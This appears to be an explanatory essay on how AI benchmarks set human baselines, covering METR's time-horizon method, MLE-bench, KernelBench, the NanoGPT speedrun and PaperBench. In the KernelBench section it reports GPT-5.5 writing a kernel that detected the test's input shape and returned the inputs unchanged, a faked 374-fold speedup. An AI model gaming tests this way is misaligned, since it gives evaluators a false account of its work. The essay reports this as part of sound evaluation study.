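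Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* draws on the HCAST paper to describe how METR recruited and paid its HCAST baseliners. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task also got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person got a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

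Witkin objects that people paid by the hour have a reason to work slowly, which would make the recorded times too long. Whether slow work pays more depends on what else the person could be doing. For example, a baseliner paid $80 an hour might get a $160 bonus for succeeding at a task that takes four hours on average. Finishing in four hours would earn $480, or $120 an hour, while finishing in eight would earn $800, or $100 an hour. A person with another task waiting would therefore do better by finishing sooner. METR says its pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, because they could expect to earn more on a different task.

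The sample is a more serious problem. Witkin puts the number of successful attempts at about three per HCAST task, or closer to four without the 21 tasks that have only estimates. That is still few, and many of the times come from the same people. Friends and former colleagues of METR's staff may also be faster or slower than other engineers. In a later METR note on the study's limitations, one of the study's main authors expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

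### From hours to a time horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here p is the model's chance of success, and t is the geometric mean of the successful human times on the task. Fitting the curve to the model's results gives h and β. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The value of β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

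If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has odds of 2 to 1 (67%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with the models' 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on individual tasks varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

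The curve assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, and that each doubling in length adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the second assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for models barely rose between two and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

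A change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for an AI agent. In one HCAST task, the agent had to find a fact in a folder of documents. METR made a messier version with meaningless file names and a vaguer prompt. People took 53 minutes on it instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

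### Errors that change the trend

METR's best-known result is that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This trend can survive some large errors in the human times. Suppose every recorded time is wrong by the same factor c. Then

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\log(ch) - \log(ct))\big) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

because the two log c terms cancel. The same curve fits equally well, with every horizon multiplied by c. METR's trend is a straight line for log h against release date, and multiplying every h by c moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If the baseliners were all twice as slow as they should have been, a four-hour horizon would really be two hours, and horizons would still double every seven months.

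An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose recorded times are right for one-hour tasks but increasingly too long above that, so that the true time in hours is

$$t_{\text{true}} = t^{0.8}$$

If a task recorded as taking t hours really takes t^0.8 hours, a recorded ten hours is really 6.3 hours. This multiplies log t by 0.8, so the log of the time horizon h and the slope of its trend are also multiplied by 0.8. The doubling time therefore rises from 7 months to 7/0.8 = 8.75 months.

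Witkin thinks the human baselines overestimate the time needed for long tasks more than for short ones, because engineers with the right speciality might finish the long tasks much sooner, while very short tasks leave little room to go faster. METR replies in a note that the tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error tied to length would have little effect on the long-run trend. The time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes). If o3's horizon were really 55 minutes, there would be 10.7 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 9% longer.

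Doubling times estimated over short periods are more sensitive to this mistake. In a year with three doublings, it would remove one and lengthen the doubling time from four months to six. METR acknowledges a version of this point in its note, crediting METR's Tom Cunningham: most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on the task set. When METR moved to version 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human time estimates for 26. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

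In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that nobody completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain than the trend, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

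ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and has asked METR for the data. If it did, the recorded times for the long tasks are shorter than they would have been with the baseliners who did the short tasks. Progress would then have been faster than the trend suggests, which is the opposite of Witkin's conclusion.

### What to do with failed attempts

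Imagine a task that three people try. One finishes in an hour, another finishes in four, and the third stops after six hours without a working result. There are several ways to turn these attempts into a task length:

| Method | Calculation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes (METR's method) | √(1 × 4) | 2 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of the successes | (1 + 4) / 2 | 2.5 hours |
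| Exponential model, counting the failure | (1 + 4 + 6) / 2 | 5.5 hours |

Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean because a few very slow attempts affect it less and because it better predicts the models' success. METR estimates in a note that using arithmetic means would increase task lengths by about 25% on average, which is also the difference here.

The exponential model assumes that people who are still working have the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have already worked. The three people worked for 11 hours in total and produced two completions, so the model gives an arithmetic mean of 5.5 hours. The arithmetic mean of the two successful times alone is 2.5 hours, so counting the failure more than doubles the length. The geometric mean under the same model would be about 3.1 hours, compared with METR's 2.

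METR itself counts failures when it compares time horizons across different kinds of work. There it estimates the average total human time needed if people tried a task one after another until somebody succeeded. In the example, an attempt lasts 3⅔ hours on average and two in three succeed, which again gives 5.5 hours. For OSWorld, METR divided the human times by 0.7236, the students' success rate, so a two-minute task became about two minutes and 46 seconds.

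METR makes no such adjustment for its own tasks, partly because it would need many more attempts to work out how the chance of success grows with time on each task. It also considers many of the failures irrelevant to models. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were interrupted or got bored.

Boredom is a fairly weak reason to drop a failed attempt, because someone who quits after six hours has still shown that the task takes them more than six hours. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics behind the exponential model, is designed to use such information. Lack of expertise is a better reason, since we learn little about how long a qualified person needs from someone who would never have finished. Quick exits barely affect the exponential estimate, which would be 2.55 hours if the third person had quit after six minutes.

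Dropping failed human attempts biases task lengths downward, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to run out of time or give up. This makes models' time horizons look too short. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where baseliners often succeeded less than half the time, so METR may be underestimating how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are now. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

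Random error in the task lengths has the opposite effect, inflating the horizons of the strongest models. The tasks that seem longest are probably those whose times happen to be too high, just as the highest marks in an exam partly reflect luck. A 2026 analysis by METR suggests that correcting for this would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though the uncertainty is large. The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, so applying only one would be misleading.

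Witkin also complains that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, and expects that including it would make the intervals enormous. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals widened by only 14%. But that calculation treats the baseliners as a fair sample of the relevant professionals, which Witkin disputes.

### Comparing models with human success rates

Kwa and colleagues also fitted their curve to the baseliners' results, as if the baseliners were another model. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, so it expected a human time horizon of around eight hours. The result was about 90 minutes, shorter than o3's 110 minutes.

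Some critics think that METR should take human success rates more seriously. A 50% standard has no particular connection to what people achieve, and on many long tasks the baseliners didn't meet it. These critics would look for the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than people. If the human curve has horizon H and slope β_H, the two curves cross at the length T for which

$$\beta(\log h - \log T) = \beta_H(\log H - \log T)$$

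Suppose people have a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.5, and a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 1. The curves cross at 160 minutes, where both succeed 43% of the time. The model is more reliable on shorter tasks, and people are more reliable on longer ones because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

METR responds that the human success rates are artificially low because its pay scheme, meant to collect successful times cheaply, gave people a good reason to abandon a task that was going badly. Since the people a model beats often weren't determined to finish, METR warns against comparing the 1.5 hours directly with models' horizons.

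The crossing point is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the model's slope were 0.6 instead of 1, with the same horizon of 120 minutes, the crossing point would move from 160 minutes to about eight hours and 25 minutes. If the slopes were equal, the curves would never cross, and the model would seem to beat people at every length, even those nobody has tested. A modest error in the human slope could change the result this much, and that slope depends on the failures that METR distrusts.

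The incentive problem also affects the time estimates, though. If people dropped tasks that were going slowly, the remaining successes are disproportionately quick, and METR builds its whole scale from those times. Paying a new group of baseliners to persist would improve both the success rates and the time estimates. The critics' question about human reliability is a good one, but until someone does that, it can't be answered well with METR's data.

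### Contractors and maintainers

METR's baseliners had not seen their tasks before. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing maintainers' and contractors' times on five real issues, one of which they split in two. A maintainer then scored the work as if reviewing an ordinary code change, where 0.75 or more meant it was good enough to merge. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

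Only four of the six resulting tasks have both times:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1.0 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1.0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

The study summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times as long. The lowest ratio comes from a contractor whose work still needed changes before it could be merged, so the ratio for finished work on that issue would have been higher.

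Four pairs of times are too few to show whether contractors take a fixed multiple of a maintainer's time or a fixed amount of extra time. The extra time in the table ranges from 64 to 93 minutes, which is much less variation than in the ratio. Perhaps newcomers need an hour or so to learn an unfamiliar codebase and then work at a roughly normal pace. A job that takes a maintainer eight hours would then take a contractor a little over nine. If the ratio of 14 held instead, it would take 112 hours. The one long issue in the set, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no contractor time to compare.

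METR's recordings give some support to the idea that each task adds a fixed amount of overhead time. Staff watched 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. The contractors' times on a handful of SWE-bench Verified tasks are also consistent with this, as they far exceeded OpenAI's estimates on the easiest tasks but not on the longer ones. That mismatch probably helps to explain why a trend based on OpenAI's estimates has a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks over a similar period.

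If paid professionals need a fixed amount of extra time on each task, measuring in maintainers' hours would greatly reduce the measured length of short tasks but barely change that of long ones. Horizons would be shorter, especially for older models, and would have grown faster. This is again the opposite of Witkin's argument, although Witkin uses the same experiment to show that METR's times are too long.

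The models performed on these issues roughly as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 runs. Contractors often didn't know the tools and had to ask things like "what is DVC?", while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

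METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Its HCAST tasks need less background knowledge than these issues did, so the gap between newcomers and experienced staff is probably smaller on them. A company can't use METR's chart to determine whether an agent could replace two hours of a senior engineer's time on a familiar project.

### Long tasks without measured times

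Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, five have times that count as measured, but even these may not come from timing people until they finished. HCAST baseliners could be paid for at most eight hours on a task, so few of them could have recorded a longer time. Version 1.1 also contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, whose length METR set at eight hours. The counts match in the first version too, where six long tasks count as measured and the time ratings cover six RE-Bench tasks. If these are the same tasks, none of the 31 lengths comes from timing people to completion.

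The other 26 lengths are estimates. The best models now succeed on most of the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on these estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

METR's 2026 analysis shows that this estimate is sensitive to how it is calculated. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduces it from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench. Capping every task length at eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

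Oddly, giving the model credit for every task shorter than 15 minutes, including the few it had failed, lowers its horizon to nine hours. Failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply. More results on tasks of 20 or 40 hours would constrain the curve at long task lengths, but no task in the set is longer than 30 hours.

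In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A METR employee who posts as LawrenceC had already commented on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April. He accepted that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what version 1.1 could accurately measure.

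The post argues that METR should add more long tasks, since it has the money. Suppose METR timed people on 30 tasks that take 40 hours each, and wanted three successful attempts per task. If half of all attempts failed, also after 40 hours, it would need six attempts per task, or 7,200 hours in total. That is nearly three times all the human work in the 2025 study, and at HCAST's rates it would cost $360,000 to $720,000 before bonuses.

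LawrenceC replied that money isn't the only problem. METR and Epoch AI had built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but it turned out to be less representative than METR's existing tasks, and models were already solving part of it during development. Another commenter pointed out that the incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. Real work that lasts more than two days is also rarely self-contained, because people ask colleagues questions or change the goal along the way, so a test of one person working in isolation resembles the job less as the task gets longer.

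The same commenter suggested training AI judges to estimate task lengths, which would remove the need to time people. Such a judge would have to learn from measured times, and METR has few if any longer than eight hours. It could make estimates cheaper and more consistent, but its estimate for a 100-hour task would still be an extrapolation.

### METR's position in November 2026

METR has since extended its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its update of 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update still includes time horizons, and an appendix covers difficulty estimation and human baselining.

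According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. METR therefore seems to have kept human time as its unit while accepting that the times for the longest tasks will often be estimated rather than measured.

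Other new tasks are open-ended, and their human standard is expert judgement of the work instead of working time. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This standard depends on which experts METR asks and how far they agree.

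## MLE-bench, KernelBench and the NanoGPT speedrun: earlier human work as the standard

Timing skilled people on long tasks is expensive, so some evaluators compare agents with work that people finished before the benchmark existed. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses the final rankings of old machine-learning competitions. KernelBench, from Stanford, uses ordinary code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. METR has used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public series of records for training a small language model quickly. The people who did this work weren't trying to set a baseline for AI, and their effort varied widely.

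### MLE-bench: places on a Kaggle leaderboard

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which teams build a model from example data with answers and submit its predictions for other data whose answers Kaggle keeps hidden. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished competitions into tasks for agents. A program scores the agent's predictions and looks up where that score would have placed on the original leaderboard.

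Leaderboard places are easier to compare across competitions than raw scores, because the score needed for a gold medal varies widely. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) normalises gold-medal scores so that perfect predictions count as 1. On this scale, gold required only 0.10 in a competition about chatbot answers, but 0.996 in one on tabular data.

Kaggle's medal cut-offs depend on the number of teams:

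| Teams | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Last place to earn bronze (example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 40% | 20th of 50 (detecting insults) |
| 100–249 | Top 10 | Top 20% | Top 40% | 64th of 162 (cleaning up scanned documents) |
| 250–999 | Top 10, plus one per 500 teams | Top 50 | Top 100 | 100th of 462 (requests for free pizza) |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10, plus one per 500 teams | Top 5% | Top 10% | 333rd of 3,330 (recognising icebergs) |

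The 3,330 teams in the iceberg competition include six full groups of 500, so the top 16 earn gold.

MLE-bench's main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Under Kaggle's medal rules, between 10% and 40% of the teams in a competition earn at least bronze, so an average team's medal rate falls in that range. Many teams probably made only a casual effort. Chan and colleagues liken the top of the scale to the best Kaggle contestants after years of work, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different competitions. But those nine chose which competitions to enter, and their medal counts leave out the competitions where they won nothing.

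Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The medal cut-offs therefore come from Kaggle's original test set, while the agent is scored on the new one. Chan and colleagues checked that Kaggle's sample submissions scored similarly on both, and they expect scores to be comparable on average. The comparison can be much less reliable for a single competition. One kidney-image competition had only eight labelled samples, so the agent trains on five and is scored on the other three.

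Small differences between test sets matter most when leaderboard scores are close together. The benchmark's code page, OpenAI's *mle bench*, lists three competitions in which the top score is barely better than the median, and four whose files leak the test answers. In the pizza competition, a field with the giver's username reveals whether a request for pizza succeeded. OpenAI has postponed the fixes until a second version to keep existing leaderboard entries comparable.

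### Agents and contestants

MLE-bench gives agents 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) for each competition, while human contestants often had weeks or months. In the original study, giving GPT-4o 100 hours raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. In many competitions, contestants could also make up to five submissions a day and see a score for each, whereas agents can check only that their file has a valid format.

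Newer technology favours the agents. Some of the competitions date from 2013, and agents can use methods invented since then. Their training data may also include the winners' solutions. Chan and colleagues found no sign that this had raised GPT-4o's scores, but they did not claim the same for later models. Some of these differences favour the agents and others favour the humans, and nobody has measured their combined effect by giving a group of people the agents' tools and 24 hours.

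The best system in the 2024 study, o1-preview with a scaffold built for Kaggle, earned medals in 16.9% of competitions, about what an average team might manage. By November 2026, the best rate was far higher. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini models earned medals in 70.7% of competitions with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours. The longer run produced 22 bronze, 16 silver and 19 gold medals. The second day added only four medals, and each figure comes from a single run, so some of the increase may be luck.

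OpenAI's leaderboard has a higher entry, Disarray at 77.8%, but OpenAI marks it as using known leaks. The best unmarked entries, from early 2026, scored 61.3%. The four leaks on OpenAI's list could add at most 5.3 points to a score, so they can't explain the whole gap.

The medal rate also hides differences between competitions and between methods. *MLE-World* (2026) found that 12 of the 17 competitions it examined from this set produced no gold medals in its runs, while the 50-team insults competition produced more than half of all golds. One method beat another by 9.8 points on gold medals but was 4.4 points behind on the average share of leaderboard entries it outperformed. *MLE-World* uses that share as its main measure, so moving from 2,000th place to 500th earns credit.

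### KernelBench: ordinary code as the reference

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one or more calculations on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. *KernelBench* (2025) has 250 main tasks, each with a working piece of PyTorch code. The model must write a faster version that gives the same results. The PyTorch code is therefore both the answer key and the standard for speed:

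$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{running time of the PyTorch code}}{\text{running time of the model's code}}$$

Suppose the PyTorch code takes 12 milliseconds and the model's version takes 8. The speedup is 12/8 = 1.5. If changing one setting cuts the PyTorch time to 6 milliseconds, the speedup falls to 6/8 = 0.75, although the model's code hasn't changed.

One setting lets recent Nvidia processors multiply matrices in TF32, a slightly less precise number format, with very little loss of accuracy. The standard KernelBench test leaves it off. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned it on and added hidden tests. GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch then fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch's on average. No model tested reached an average of 1.

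The setting mattered most on tasks that chain several operations together, where it alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the setting then cut it to 0.90. One of the kernels the hidden tests caught was for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test inputs are all positive, so GPT-5.5 wrote code that recognised the test's input shape and returned the numbers unchanged. This code had a measured speedup of 374. KernelBench averages are geometric means, so in a set of 100 tasks this one result would raise the average by about 6%.

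Models can still improve on PyTorch when it uses the fast hardware. In another number format, where PyTorch does so by default, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on the chained operations. But much of the original figure came from a setting that any user could have changed without AI.

### METR's filtering of KernelBench

METR had found other problems a year earlier and removed 45 of the 250 tasks for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). One flawed task was to compute mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A model can return this constant without doing the calculation, which would make its speedup meaningless.

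METR also removed tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, because the checker accepted errors of up to 0.01 and a program that returned only zeros would have passed. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later update from the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, repaired most of the flawed tasks instead of dropping them. It also enlarged tasks that ran so briefly that the time needed to start a kernel hid any difference in quality.

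On the tasks it kept plus 14 harder ones, METR reported a speedup of 1.81 for o3-mini, an older and weaker model than GPT-5.5. METR gave the model hundreds of attempts per task, while Zhang and colleagues gave theirs five. METR also recorded a speedup of 1 whenever the model failed to beat the PyTorch code. If a model's code runs four times as fast as PyTorch on one task and a quarter as fast on another, the geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25) = 1, but under METR's rule it is √(4 × 1) = 2. The rule suits someone who can always keep the old code, but it prevents the average from ever falling below 1.

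Neither result compares models with kernel engineers. METR describes the reference code as naive and closer to what a small research group would use. Leading AI companies may spend about five engineer-years speeding up each new model design. METR's agents couldn't adapt one of the best human-written kernels to new requirements.

*KernelBench v0.1* describes a standard based on a processor's specifications rather than human effort. These specifications set a minimum time for a calculation. For one large matrix multiplication on an H100, the minimum is about 0.138 milliseconds, and any kernel that appears faster must be cheating or mistimed. The benchmark's developers use this limit to catch false results, but it could also show how much room for improvement a reference leaves.

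### NanoGPT: putting a price on past records

The NanoGPT speedrun began in May 2024. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible, always on eight H100 processors. They had set 82 records by April 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to under two.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents one NanoGPT speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. The models of the time struggled even when given detailed explanations of the change. In July 2026, METR published a study of how much agents could improve on a recent record and what people would have charged for the same gain.

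METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress, because no one had recorded the hours worked. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They remembered spending a total of 142 hours on a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record from the code and discussions, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records covered in the interviews, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 per 1%.

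The two methods agree partly because METR used the interviews to correct the model. The correction is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.62. Applying this range to the model's 10-hour estimate gives a cost of roughly $1,600 to $3,900.

METR's figure leaves out some work entirely. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also leaves out the work on the research papers behind some of the ideas and the time of people who tried but never set a record. The true total could easily be twice METR's figure.

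### The expenditure horizon

METR compares people and agents by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below it and less on budgets above it. Unlike the time horizon, this measure counts partial progress and includes the cost of computing.

In this invented example, the agent finds its easiest improvements early, while people make steady progress:

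| Money spent | Agent's gain | People at $1,250 per 1% | People at $2,500 per 1% | People at $5,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.60% | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| $1,000 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| $3,000 | 1.20% | 2.40% | 1.20% | 0.60% |
| $6,250 | 1.25% | 5.00% | 2.50% | 1.25% |

If human work costs $2,500 per 1% gain, the two curves cross at $3,000, where both have gained 1.2%. They cross at $1,000 if the true human cost is half as much, and at $6,250 if it is twice as much.

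The curves cross only if the agent's returns fall off faster than people's. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that this is what usually happens now, because agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all. An agent that kept improving as steadily as people, at a lower price, would have no expenditure horizon.

### What the agents achieved

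METR started six models from record 78 of the NanoGPT speedrun, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each run had a budget of up to about $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their programs again, and their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 gaining about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

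METR also recalculated the best two horizons with human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%. Its results put limits on what a twofold error would do. Dividing Opus 4.8's horizon by the human cost gives the agent's gain at the crossing, which is 1.32% at $2,500 and 1.44% at $10,000. At $5,000, the gain must lie between these, so the horizon must lie between $6,600 and $7,200. The other limits follow in the same way:

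| Human cost per 1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (METR) | $120 | $160 |
| $1,250 (half) | $150 to $1,650 | $200 to $1,150 |
| $2,500 (METR's main estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $5,000 (double) | $6,600 to $7,200 | $4,600 to $4,700 |
| $10,000 (METR) | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons roughly double if human labour costs twice as much as METR estimates, and fall by at least half, perhaps by 95%, if it costs half as much. The missing hours suggest that METR's estimate is too low, which would make the true horizons longer, but still small. METR values all the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 at about $250,000, and doubling the cost of labour would double that figure too.

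The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because human records count only after the project's maintainer accepts them, while METR credited the agents with every gain that survived retiming. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described much of the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Those changes amount to gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which people would have produced for roughly $2,250 and $1,250 respectively.

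METR thinks its scaffold wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Several stronger models have come out since, so the 2026 horizons are probably out of date.

Early and late starting records both have drawbacks. When METR started some runs from record 12, set in 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements", which it had learned in training. Starting from a later record avoids this, but AI systems contributed to the later records. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, after two other systems had made smaller gains. An agent that starts from record 78 is therefore competing partly with earlier agents, which may already have found the improvements that are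 easiest for AI.

### What a 1% gain is worth

| Reference | Who produced it | Effort behind it |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench medal cut-offs | From dozens to thousands of competing teams | Often weeks or months per team |
| KernelBench code | Programmers writing ordinary PyTorch | Little tuning of the code itself, though PyTorch calls highly tuned libraries |
| NanoGPT record 78 | Contributors to a two-year public contest, and a few AI systems | Most of an estimated 1,650 hours |

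GPT-5.5's original speedup of 1.43 on KernelBench means its code took 30% less time than the reference. Cutting a late NanoGPT record by 30% would require about 36 successive improvements of 1%. At METR's rate, that would cost nearly $90,000 in human work, if people could still find that many improvements. On KernelBench's chained operations, changing one setting cut the running time by more than 30%.

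METR estimates that the cost of each 1% improvement also rose within the speedrun, from about $200 before record 19 to about $2,500 afterwards. Early contributors mostly brought in techniques that other researchers had already developed, and METR didn't count the cost of developing them. Later contributors had to invent more of their own, and an invented improvement took about eight times as much work per 1% as a borrowed one. An agent that gains 1% on an early record may therefore have done what would take a person who knows the research literature a couple of hours, while the same gain on record 78 would take that person about two days.

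## PaperBench and TasteVal: researchers given the same task as the model

Kaggle contestants and NanoGPT contributors worked under different conditions from agents, and evaluators can only estimate how much this matters. Evaluators can instead recruit skilled people and give them the agent's task, with similar instructions and hardware. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2025 for PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning research. Two of PaperBench's creators did it more thoroughly in October 2026 for TasteVal, which tests how well a model chooses experiments.

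### A rubric in place of a reference solution

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets a paper and clarifications from its authors, and has to write code from scratch that reproduces the results. It can search the web but can't look at the authors' code. When it finishes, the evaluators run its code on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

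Starace and colleagues judge replications by a rubric rather than by the code that each paper's authors released. That code is often incomplete or faulty, and they don't expect it to earn full marks. The rubric breaks the replication down into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. There are 8,316 of these pass-or-fail criteria across all the papers, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Some cover whether the replication's code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether its results match the paper's.

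Each branch of the rubric has a weight for its importance, and its score is the weighted average of the parts below it. In an invented example, the code branch has a weight of 2, and the execution and results branches have a weight of 1 each. An agent meets three-quarters of the code criteria, half of the execution criteria and none of the results criteria:

$$\frac{2(0.75) + 1(0.5) + 1(0)}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.50$$

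If the results branch were weighted 2 and the code branch 1, the same work would score 31%. Starace and colleagues accept that many other rubrics for these papers would be just as valid.

Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric and then revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took many tens of hours per paper. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. Each rubric describes a complete replication, but PaperBench has no example of one, so the highest achievable score is unknown. In SWE-bench, by contrast, the gold patch shows that at least one solution passes the tests.

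Grading is also slow, since an expert can need tens of hours to mark one submission. OpenAI's o3-mini model does it for about $66. On human-graded attempts at five papers, it had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both wrong passes and wrong fails lower it. The model graded results well (0.94) but was less reliable on code (0.72), and submissions earn most of their marks for code in practice.

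### The PaperBench human study

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one, after screening their CVs and giving them a technical test. The study covered four of PaperBench's 20 papers, with three separate attempts at each. Participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating. They received nearly the same instructions as the agents and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Most attempts used one A10 graphics processor, but four used a faster A100 because A10s were scarce.

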